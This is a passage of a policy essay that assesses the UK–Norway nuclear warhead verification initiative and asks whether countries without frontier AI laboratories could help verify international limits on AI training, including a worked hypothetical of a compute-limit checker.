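Supporters say the collaboration proved that non-nuclear-weapon states can contribute, and the record supports them on several points. Norwegians criticised Britain's earlier research, helped to design the information barrier and later found faults in its software. Plant adds that joint research between the two classes of state drew suspicion when it began, but that many specialists now consider it unremarkable, perhaps even essential. He counts that change as a success of the initiative.

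Sceptics object that a nuclear-weapon state can present the exercises, reports and conference events it sponsors as evidence that it takes Article VI seriously, while keeping its weapons. In 2007 Margaret Beckett, then foreign secretary, said she wanted Britain to be a "disarmament laboratory". Plant asks whether Britain became a laboratory only for the diplomacy of disarmament.

VERTIC's observers recorded in 2010 that the UK mainly wanted other states to understand how difficult dismantlement is, and would treat workable procedures as a bonus. The difficulties were real, as the Norwegians who encountered them in December 2010 said afterwards, and a non-nuclear-weapon state that understands them can also tell when a host is exaggerating. A sceptic will still suspect the UK of preparing an excuse, because a government that has taught others how hard dismantlement is will face less pressure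 to do it. The observers' account shows what the UK wanted from the early exercises, but not whether its motive was honest.

Plant had inside knowledge of the programme. He had presented AWE's verification research to an academic meeting in 2016 and, with Høibråten of FFI, had explained the information barrier to other governments' experts. The slides from the academic meeting, AWE (2016), list briefings at NPT conferences among the programme's activities, alongside technical research and preparation for future treaties, so diplomacy was an open aim of the work.

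His verdict is a "mixed scorecard". He thinks Britain deserves praise for working on practical details with non-nuclear-weapon states, but that for most of its life the programme aimed more at diplomacy than at serious technical progress. As part of his evidence, he estimates the research budget at £2–3 million a year, which he describes as less than 0.01 per cent of spending on the nuclear weapons programme. But he puts that spending at over £40 billion across ten years, or about £4 billion a year, which makes the share between 0.05 and 0.08 per cent, larger than he states but still tiny. The United States was spending more, around $5 million a year, on university research in this field alone, while Britain funded no such research outside the government's own programme.

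He also found that the programme had not involved the military unit that carries out Britain's existing arms control commitments. If the government had expected to host inspectors soon, that unit would have been an obvious participant.

Britain's decisions about its own warheads matter more here than the budget. It had made large cuts since the Cold War, but no other country verified them. In 2019 it still planned to reduce the stockpile from 225 warheads to 180 by the mid-2020s, but the UK Government's 2025 draft report gave the limit as 260. Britain had raised the limit during the years when the Quad was practising how to track warheads as they left service. In June 2025 Britain also announced that it would join NATO's nuclear sharing mission, with aircraft able to carry American bombs. Riley argues that this does not create a second British nuclear capability, because the bombs stay under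 American control.

The research did not necessarily hold disarmament back. Plant explains that British planners want to be able to strike a target behind Moscow's missile defences, which sets a minimum size for the force. If he is right, cancelling the exercises would not have reduced the number of warheads. The sceptics' charge is better understood as one about political cover, since the research may have made it easier for Britain to justify keeping weapons it would have kept anyway.

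The UK did little to publicise its other verification work, which suggests that reputation was not its only purpose. The most substantial research was with the United States, and the UK kept quiet about it for over a decade. It also gave little publicity to a meeting with China's nuclear weapons laboratory at Mianyang, and none to its exchanges with Sweden. The UK probably ran a small but serious technical programme, did the sensitive part with an ally that already knew its secrets, and took the part with Norway to the NPT conferences, where joint work with a non-nuclear-weapon state would impress people most.

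Plant suggests steps Britain could take to show that it intends to use the research. It could state the conditions under which it would accept verified arms control, pay independent academics to work on the subject, and plan its new warhead facilities with inspectors in mind. For a new assembly plant, the government had promised only to consider how the building "might help to facilitate the future verification of weapons dismantlement". He advises Norway, Sweden and Finland to decide how far to cooperate based on whether Britain takes such steps. That is good advice, because much of the research's apparent credibility comes from these countries' involvement, which they could withhold.

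### What European specialists thought

*Beyond the Disarmament Impasse*, a 2020 paper from the London defence institute RUSI, combined a literature review with a survey of people in Europe who work on the NPT, including government officials. Its author, Cristina Varriale, calls the findings tentative.

Respondents broadly regarded Britain's technical work as a positive contribution to the NPT. Officials were more favourable than non-officials, and people with more than six years in the field were less favourable than those with less experience. The survey does not show why experienced respondents were less favourable. They may be better judges of such work, or they may be tired of hearing about it.

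When asked about priorities for the next Review Conference, the respondents put political obstacles to disarmament above technical ones. The results also suggested that they would value verification research less if no practical disarmament followed. Most thought China was the most important country for Britain to bring into the work, ahead of Russia and the nuclear-armed states outside the NPT.

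A survey like this can show that Britain's reputation improved, but not whether disarmament came any closer. A substantial share of these specialists did not understand how the Quad supported Britain's disarmament policy. That counts against the harshest view of British motives, that the Quad was meant as a publicity exercise, because it publicized the policy poorly.

The survey is also not a fully independent check on Plant's conclusions, because he directed the RUSI programme in which Varriale worked. All the respondents belonged to the European NPT community, so their approval is weak evidence of opinion in Egypt, Brazil or Indonesia.

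The British Pugwash review of 2012 cannot settle the matter for either side, because it did not cover the work with Norway. Anderson and colleagues carried out the review at the Ministry of Defence's request and agreed to that omission. Their terms also limited them to technical questions, excluding national and international politics. Security-cleared members of the group received detailed briefings at AWE and the ministry, and the review is a useful source on Britain's own research.

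### Whom can Norway stand for?

Britain assigns its nuclear forces to the defence of NATO. Norway is a member, so in a real inspection the Norwegians would be checking the removal of weapons that help protect their own country. In 2026 Norway also defended NATO's *extended deterrence*, its reliance on nuclear weapons to protect allies, saying that it predated the NPT and was essential to making the treaty feasible. Many non-nuclear-weapon states disagree. Jane Kinninmont of the United Nations Association-UK told the parliamentary meeting in June 2026 that the treaty banning nuclear weapons now reflects the views of most UN members.

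Sweden was outside NATO at the time of the Quad's 2017 exercise, but it joined in March 2024 and took part in the alliance's nuclear exercise the following year, as Breaking Defense (2025) reported. All four Quad partners were NATO allies by the time they met at Sandia. The wider partnership that the United States launched includes countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, but China and Russia only observed its first phase and stayed out of the second, according to Hiroshima for Global Peace's *(10) Verifications of Nuclear Weapons Reductions*.

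Norway's alliances make no difference to much of the technical work. A seal that peels off painted concrete, or a fault in the information barrier's software, would cause the same problem for a Brazilian inspector as for a Norwegian one.

They matter more for access. Under the NPT, Norway has no advantage over other non-nuclear-weapon states in access to bomb design information, but a host can choose to share ordinary military secrets with a friend. Britain might one day show an ally the plans of a storage building or tell it how convoys move, but it would be much slower to share these with a country that might pass them to Russia. An inspection that worked with Norwegians could therefore fail with others simply because the host gave them less access.

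The greatest difficulty is convincing countries that take no part in the inspection. Suppose a third state thinks there is an even chance that the host has cheated, and that inspectors would detect cheating 95 per cent of the time. If it trusts the inspectors completely, a clean report lowers its estimate to about 5 per cent. But if it thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that inspectors from an ally of the host would keep quiet about a violation, the detection rate it assumes falls to 0.95 × 0.7, or about 67 per cent, and a clean report lowers its estimate only to about 25 per cent. Better equipment cannot bring that figure below about 23 per cent, because the remaining doubt is about the inspectors.

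A mixed team would help, provided that some of its members came from states with no reason to protect the host. LETTERPRESS tried a multilateral inspection body, but its members were close partners. The King's exercises involved a wider range of countries, with students from Egypt, Russia and South Africa playing inspectors, but the students did not represent their governments. In a better test, Britain would admit official inspectors from a country such as Brazil to a mock dismantlement, then ask governments that trust neither Britain nor NATO whether they believed the inspectors' report.

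## Could states without frontier AI laboratories help verify AI agreements in the same way?

The United States and China develop the most capable AI models, and Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) calls their lead "a significant conundrum" for the rest of the world. If the two countries agreed to restrict what their frontier AI laboratories may train, other governments would be in roughly the same position as Norway in 2007, affected by the outcome but dependent on other states' promises.

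Such promises already exist without any way to check them. In November 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

Verification could also reveal a laboratory's secrets. The most valuable are usually its *model weights*, the numbers set during training. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own chips. An inspector might also learn how the laboratory trains its models or guards its data centres.

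In a similar AI initiative, Britain would be in Norway's position. Tom Milton writes in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that Britain does not train frontier models. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. Milton runs Amodo, a Sheffield firm that develops AI verification equipment, and admits to "talking our own book".

People who write about AI verification often cite nuclear precedents, but they don't usually cite the UK–Norway Initiative. Milton cites mock inspections that Britain held at its own sensitive sites in 1988 and 1990. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, published by Amodo, cites the Joint Verification Experiment, an American–Soviet trial. The longest study of the nuclear precedent, by Mauricio Baker, has 126 references, none of them to the work with Norway. Applying that work to AI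 is therefore an inference, and how far it holds depends on how similar verifying AI agreements is to verifying warhead dismantlement.

### What Baker took from nuclear history

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, examined non-proliferation treaties, American–Russian arms limits and bans on nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest widely used verification system had no known major failure, though some weaker predecessors did fail. Until the 1990s the IAEA mostly checked declared facilities, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in buildings next to its declared ones. Outsiders discovered the programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. Dozens of states then gave the agency more authority to look for undeclared sites.

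Baker applied this history to one kind of AI rule, a restriction on training that needs thousands of specialised chips. Mechanisms in the chips would support the checks. The main obstacles would be secrecy, cost and the lack of precedents, but Baker concluded that substantial preparation would reduce each to a level that states had managed before. The United States and the Soviet Union had told each other where their nuclear bases were, and inspectors under New START counted the warhead-carrying parts of missiles through soft covers. States had also built their strongest verification systems gradually, as when the IAEA began with research reactors.

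This argument depends mostly on the condition about preparation, which includes inventing a private, secure and affordable way to check AI chips. That is a large part of the original problem. Baker calls the preparations "tall orders" and leaves open whether anyone can verify AI rules without exposing valuable research. Baker did most of the work as a contractor for OpenAI, one of the companies that such rules would bind.

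Baker also wrote that nuclear arms control offers no obvious analogue to verification centred on software or computer hardware. That is true of the treaties, but the research on the UK–Norway information barrier comes fairly close, because the two countries had to satisfy each other about the code and chips inside a box. The box was only their measuring instrument, though, whereas inspectors at an AI data centre would be examining computers far more complicated than the box.

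Baker recounts that, while states were negotiating the NPT, those without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would put their civil nuclear industries at a disadvantage. The nuclear-weapon states volunteered to accept IAEA safeguards on their own commercial plants, which reportedly did much to ease the concern. A country with frontier laboratories could make a similar offer by opening some of its own data centres to inspection first.

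### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking the activity a state declares from detecting activity it does not. For declared activity, inspectors have to confirm that a laboratory produced its model as reported and that the model has the required properties. For undeclared activity, they have to account for everything the known data centres did and look for hidden ones.

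Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks for this. One uses security features built into the chips. Two use external devices: *network taps*, which intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that record quantities such as power use. The other three depend on people, through whistleblowing, interviews with staff and national intelligence. These three could start with relatively little preparation. The technical layers will probably remain possible to evade until research makes substantial progress. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and for *red teams*, groups that try to defeat a system to find its faults.

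In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) outline a scheme in which data centres would contain hardware built only for verification, and a separate data centre that both sides had checked would run the sensitive calculations. They think states cannot yet verify rules on AI development in data centres, but could within a few years if they made a serious effort. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that giving inspectors access can often make up for the missing technology until it is ready. Inspectors who are allowed to walk through a data centre can rely less on their instruments.

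Some of this equipment is now under test. In mid-2026 Amodo was building a pilot system, on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, that repeats a laboratory's calculations to check them against the laboratory's claims. Lucid Computing, a start-up, was running a testbed of H100 servers with a government-funded red team, which controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. This is a stronger test than any in the UK–Norway exercises, where nobody tried to cheat. But the description comes from Amodo, which has a commercial interest in the field.

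The proposals disagree about who should take part. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The treaty would put the United States and China in charge and let each verify the other independently. Other states might join the governing council if they had significant power or some specific leverage. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) proposes a new international organisation with its own inspectors. On the forum LessWrong, eva b proposes that middle powers form a coalition and use trade restrictions to press other states, including the superpowers, to accept verification.

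### Which parts of the UK–Norway method carry over?

Joint design is the part of the initiative that carries over best to AI agreements. A verification device attached to an AI cluster would raise the same doubts as the information barrier did, and Baker and colleagues already specify that both sides should vet the network taps.

Keeping the box simple would be much harder. The UK–Norway barrier needed one 8-bit processor, but a network tap needs fast modern electronics to keep up with the traffic between thousands of chips. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) points out that nobody can yet inspect such hardware completely by physical means. A power meter is easier to examine, but it shows only how hard the chips are working.

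An AI checker could improve on the nuclear one by letting an honest laboratory contest a false alarm. Amodo is developing *packet-hashing*, which computes a short fingerprint from each piece of data that crosses the network. The fingerprint does not reveal the data, but anyone who later receives the data can confirm that it matches. If a light turned red by mistake, the laboratory could release the disputed records to a computer that both sides trusted, which would compare them with the stored fingerprints. The UK–Norway device deleted everything after each measurement, so an honest host could not contest a mistaken result this way.

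Rehearsing on harmless stand-ins should also work better than it did with warheads. A small or openly released AI model resembles a secret one much more closely than cobalt-60 resembled plutonium, because it runs on the same chips and uses the same kinds of calculation. In 2024 the US Department of Commerce announced that the British and American AI safety institutes intended to hold at least one joint safety-testing exercise on a publicly accessible model, though the purpose was to evaluate the model, not to verify an agreement.

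This stand-in is limited by its small size. The rules Baker and colleagues have in mind apply to thousands of chips running for months. In that time, chips fail, and engineers restart the run from a saved copy or change settings when something goes wrong. A checker that has only seen a smooth one-day run may mistake these interruptions for cheating, or miss cheating that looks like an interruption.

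The partners have less need to swap roles when the model is open, because a host's refusals then reveal nothing. A country without a frontier laboratory can still be a useful host, and would not be playing a part, since it may well have its own data centres. Milton suggests using those in Britain's planned AI Growth Zones, along with public supercomputers such as Isambard. Engineers from a frontier laboratory could play the inspectors there, and might discover how little they can learn from a coloured light. They would be unusually expert inspectors, as the British were in 2009, so the partners would need to repeat the trial in their real roles before drawing conclusions about anyone else.

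Managed access may be easier in a data centre than in a weapons plant because rows of similar cabinets reveal less at a glance than the shape of a bomb does, although the number of chips, the cabling and the building's security could still be sensitive. Inspectors' equipment is the greater danger, and may make access harder to manage than in a weapons plant. A device plugged into the cluster could copy the weights or give hackers a way in, so a laboratory would probably search the inspectors' instruments more carefully than the inspectors. Many data centres also serve other customers, who have not agreed to inspections. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, which is similar to the suggestion of a purpose-built plant for dismantling warheads.

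The initialization problem remains, because inspectors could watch an entire AI training run while the laboratory trained its important model somewhere else.

### A limit on training compute, from declaration to result

Suppose a first agreement covered *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform to train a model. Training compute is a good subject for such an agreement because it is a quantity. A rule against dangerous models would be harder to check, since MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an update on verification methods, describes the science of evaluating models as still in its early stages. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with nuclear inspection, where trained experts can compare physical measurements with an objective standard.

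Suppose that Arden has a frontier laboratory and Belmark has none. They agree that no training run in Arden will use more than 4 × 10²⁵ operations. (All the figures are invented.) The compute of a run is

C = n × p × u × t

where n is the number of chips, p is the most operations a chip can perform in a second, u is the fraction of that speed it achieves on average, and t is the time in seconds. Arden's laboratory plans to use 10,000 chips with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, at 40 per cent of that speed, for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. This gives

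C = 10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵

The laboratory does not want competitors to know how many chips it has or how efficiently it uses them. Arden therefore declares only that the run will stay below the limit. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes specially designed chips that could confirm that a run met agreed requirements without disclosing the exact figures.

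Engineers from both countries then write a specification for a checker. Power sensors and network taps send data to a small sealed computer, which estimates the total and shows green if the total is below the limit or red if it is above. Each country builds a copy from parts it has bought itself.

They test the copies in Belmark first. Belmark's staff train an openly released model on 64 chips, and Arden's engineers play the inspectors. Each run lasts a day and uses about 2.2 × 10²¹ operations, and the partners set a practice limit just above that amount. In 10 secretly chosen runs out of 20, Belmark's staff break the limit, for instance by disguising some of the training as ordinary use of a finished model.

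If the checker catches all ten violations, that is only a good start, because a checker that misses 26 per cent of violations would still catch ten in a row about one time in 20 (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The practice runs are also about 14,000 times smaller than the run Arden is planning.

The team next moves to Arden's data centre and repeats the trial with the same open model. The laboratory's access rules apply, and Belmark's inspectors act in their real role. Because the model is the same, if the checker does worse than it did in Belmark, the cause is probably the site or its rules. The inspectors also choose at random which checkers to install and which to take home for examination. As with the seals in December 2010, they must keep the checkers chosen for installation in sight until these are in place.

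The checker monitors the 90-day run only after this. If it works perfectly and shows green at the end, the laboratory might have done any of the four things in the table.

| What the laboratory did | Total operations | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Trained as planned | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | Green |
| Ran its chips at 55 per cent of top speed instead of 40 | 4.3 × 10²⁵ | Red |
| Trained as planned, but did a further 2 × 10²⁵ operations in an undeclared data centre | 5.1 × 10²⁵ | Green |
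| Started from a model it had secretly trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations | 6.1 × 10²⁵ | Green |

The green light therefore rules out only the second case. The third case is the Iraqi problem again, and a better checker would not solve it. Harack and colleagues assume, pessimistically, that laboratories will be able to spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency. On that assumption, Belmark would have to worry about small data centres as well as large ones.

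The fourth case is the closest to a dummy warhead, but AI inspectors can be involved from the start of a model's training, whereas nuclear inspectors cannot go back to the start of a warhead that already exists. A new model normally starts from random weights, which a computer generates from a number called a seed. If Belmark helps to choose the seed just before the run begins, the laboratory cannot have trained those weights earlier.

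Belmark then needs evidence that the laboratory trained the finished model from those random weights. The laboratory could save a copy of the model at regular points, dividing the run into 1,000 stretches. A separate cluster would repeat the first stretch and a random sample of the others, then compare the results with the saved copies. If the laboratory had faked 50 stretches, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 96 per cent of the time. Repeating the stretches would take about 6 per cent of the original computing.

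Code and data could be designed to fool this partial repetition, and Baker and colleagues list detecting them as an unsolved problem. For example, a laboratory could use a large undeclared model to write the training data for the declared one, and every stretch of the declared training would still repeat correctly. The cluster that repeats the work also has to hold everything the laboratory wants to protect, including the weights and data. Both countries therefore have to trust the cluster more than they trust the checker.

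Finally, Belmark would want to confirm that the model Arden's laboratory uses is the one it trained under observation. The paper on hardware guarantees suggests matching every publicly available model to a reported training run, which would reveal any model without a match. This would not reveal a model that a laboratory kept for its own research. Amodo's list of claims worth checking includes which model a laboratory is running internally, but checking this requires monitoring after training, possibly for years.

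### What differs when the parties are unequal

No treaty like the NPT forbids one country from sharing AI knowledge with another. Arden's government could tell Belmark the number of chips, or even let Belmark's engineers read the training code. Export controls, contracts and the laboratory's own security rules might prevent this, but Arden's government can change the export controls and negotiate over the rest.

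This freedom also makes a host's refusal harder to judge. A nuclear host can point to a legal duty that also binds the inspecting party. An AI host that refuses to discuss its network can cite only its own interests, which may be a sincere concern or an excuse. A leak could also be more damaging, because a country that obtained a model's weights would need only suitable chips to use it, while a country that learned how a warhead works would still need the plutonium.

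Another difference is that companies own most of the secrets. In the UK–Norway exercises, the host's government owned the weapon, the buildings and the information. Arden's government might sign an agreement without knowing how the laboratory trains its models, and would need the company's help to carry out the agreement. American agencies have had to ask for access. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes an executive order that invites developers to let the agencies test new models for 30 days before release, but does not oblige developers to agree. The laboratory's engineers would therefore need to work with those of the two governments to design a joint checker for AI.

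The IAEA's inspections of commercial nuclear plants are a precedent for inspecting private firms. Baker notes that Japan, a technical leader in the industry, pressed for especially strict confidentiality rules for inspectors. Companies may also have their own reasons to cooperate, because a laboratory that would like to slow down has to know that its rivals are slowing down too. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces their statement and stresses that the signatories were asking for preparations, not for a slowdown now. Fortune (2026), reporting on the letter, said that some experts favour a deal resembling nuclear arms control. However, the signatories were employees, and a company's owners could take a different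 view when an inspector asks to attach a device to the cluster.

Some countries without frontier laboratories also have leverage that Norway never had over British warheads. Milton's examples are Taiwan, where TSMC makes advanced chips; South Korea, where SK Hynix makes memory for them; and the Netherlands, where ASML makes the machines that chip factories need. In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) calls certain middle powers "technological swing states" and argues that research on the American–Chinese rivalry often overlooks them.

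Using that leverage as a threat would be costly. Leicht writes in *The Awareness Gap* that restricting ASML's exports might not serve the Netherlands' or Europe's own economic interests, and describes it as a move for desperate countries. Supplying information is more promising. Chipmakers know roughly how many chips they have sold and to whom, and inspectors could compare those records with the chips in declared data centres. If TSMC's customers had received 100,000 chips of one type and inspectors could find only 85,000, they would know to look for the other 15,000. This would help with the undeclared data centre in the hypothetical, which the checker could not detect. Smugglers and resellers would complicate the count, but neither Arden nor Belmark could begin it without the country that made the chips.

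Chip-making countries might also influence what the checks are for. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, discusses mechanisms in chips whose rules several parties could update together through a secure channel. A state that held one of the keys for these updates would have a say in every later change, a more lasting role than visiting a data centre. The laboratories would have to accept chips that outsiders could partly control, and would presumably resist.

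### Would their involvement add much?

The case against is that an agreement might include few countries besides the United States and China. MIRI argues in its draft treaty that these two countries' participation matters most, and that limiting the number of parties keeps an agreement responsive. Events so far fit this view. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that in September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and set up a channel for AI incidents. Each would probably rely on its own experts and intelligence agencies to check the other, and would have little reason to let a third country's inspectors see its data centres as well.

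Treaty records suggest the same. Andersson Sundén and colleagues analysed 99 verification arrangements in 33 agreements made between 1959 and 2015. In bilateral agreements, the parties supplied the inspectors 95 per cent of the time. An American–Chinese deal that followed this pattern would not include inspectors from Belmark.

Inspectors are also hard to find. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier laboratories may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Countries without such laboratories have fewer of these engineers. The technology also changes every 6 to 24 months, so a team that trained on last year's data centres might be out of date.

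The reply is stronger for building and testing equipment than for inspecting, because so few people do that work. Milton estimates that the world has spent less than £15 million on technical verification research for international AI agreements and has about 15 engineers working on it full-time. On those figures, Milton argues, a £10 million project would put Britain in the lead. Milton would benefit from such a project and the figures are rough, but even if the true figures were several times larger, a medium-sized country could make a noticeable difference. Four Norwegian researchers were enough to find faults in the information barrier's software.

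A third country could also host the shared data centre that Harack and colleagues propose, and they consider a neutral site as one option. Neither the United States nor China would willingly send model weights to the other's territory. Britain might not be acceptable to both either, because it is a US ally. Singapore or Switzerland might be easier for both to accept, although the host would still need to convince each side that it could keep the other's spies out.

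Joint research would be less risky for the United States and China than joint inspections. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) considers whether such cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or create opportunities for harm, and finds that verification methods may be a suitable subject. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) also discusses how the two countries could develop methods that both trust. This weakens the argument for an intermediary, because a third country's help would be welcome but not essential if American and Chinese engineers could build a checker together.

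Outsiders matter more if an agreement is meant to reassure countries beyond the two that sign it. Most governments would probably believe an American inspector's report that China had complied, since the United States would have good reason to expose a violation. But the United States and China might both prefer to overlook breaches, for example if each was exceeding the limit and knew that the other was too. Other states could not detect that from the reports alone. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that states rarely demand a special inspection of a country with a powerful patron. They therefore want events such as an unexplained rise in computing to trigger one automatically.

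They regard the history of multilateral treaties as strong precedent for a neutral body of inspectors. By their own figure, such treaties used institutional inspectors 47.4 per cent of the time, which shows that states can accept neutral inspectors but often do not.

Britain could try some of this. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) argues that it could use its G20 presidency to lead on international safeguards, but that it needs the support of the United States and China. Any joint experiment faces the same limit. Belmark can design a checker, test it on open models and invite red teams to break it without anybody's permission, but it can attach the checker to a frontier training run only if Arden and its laboratory agree.
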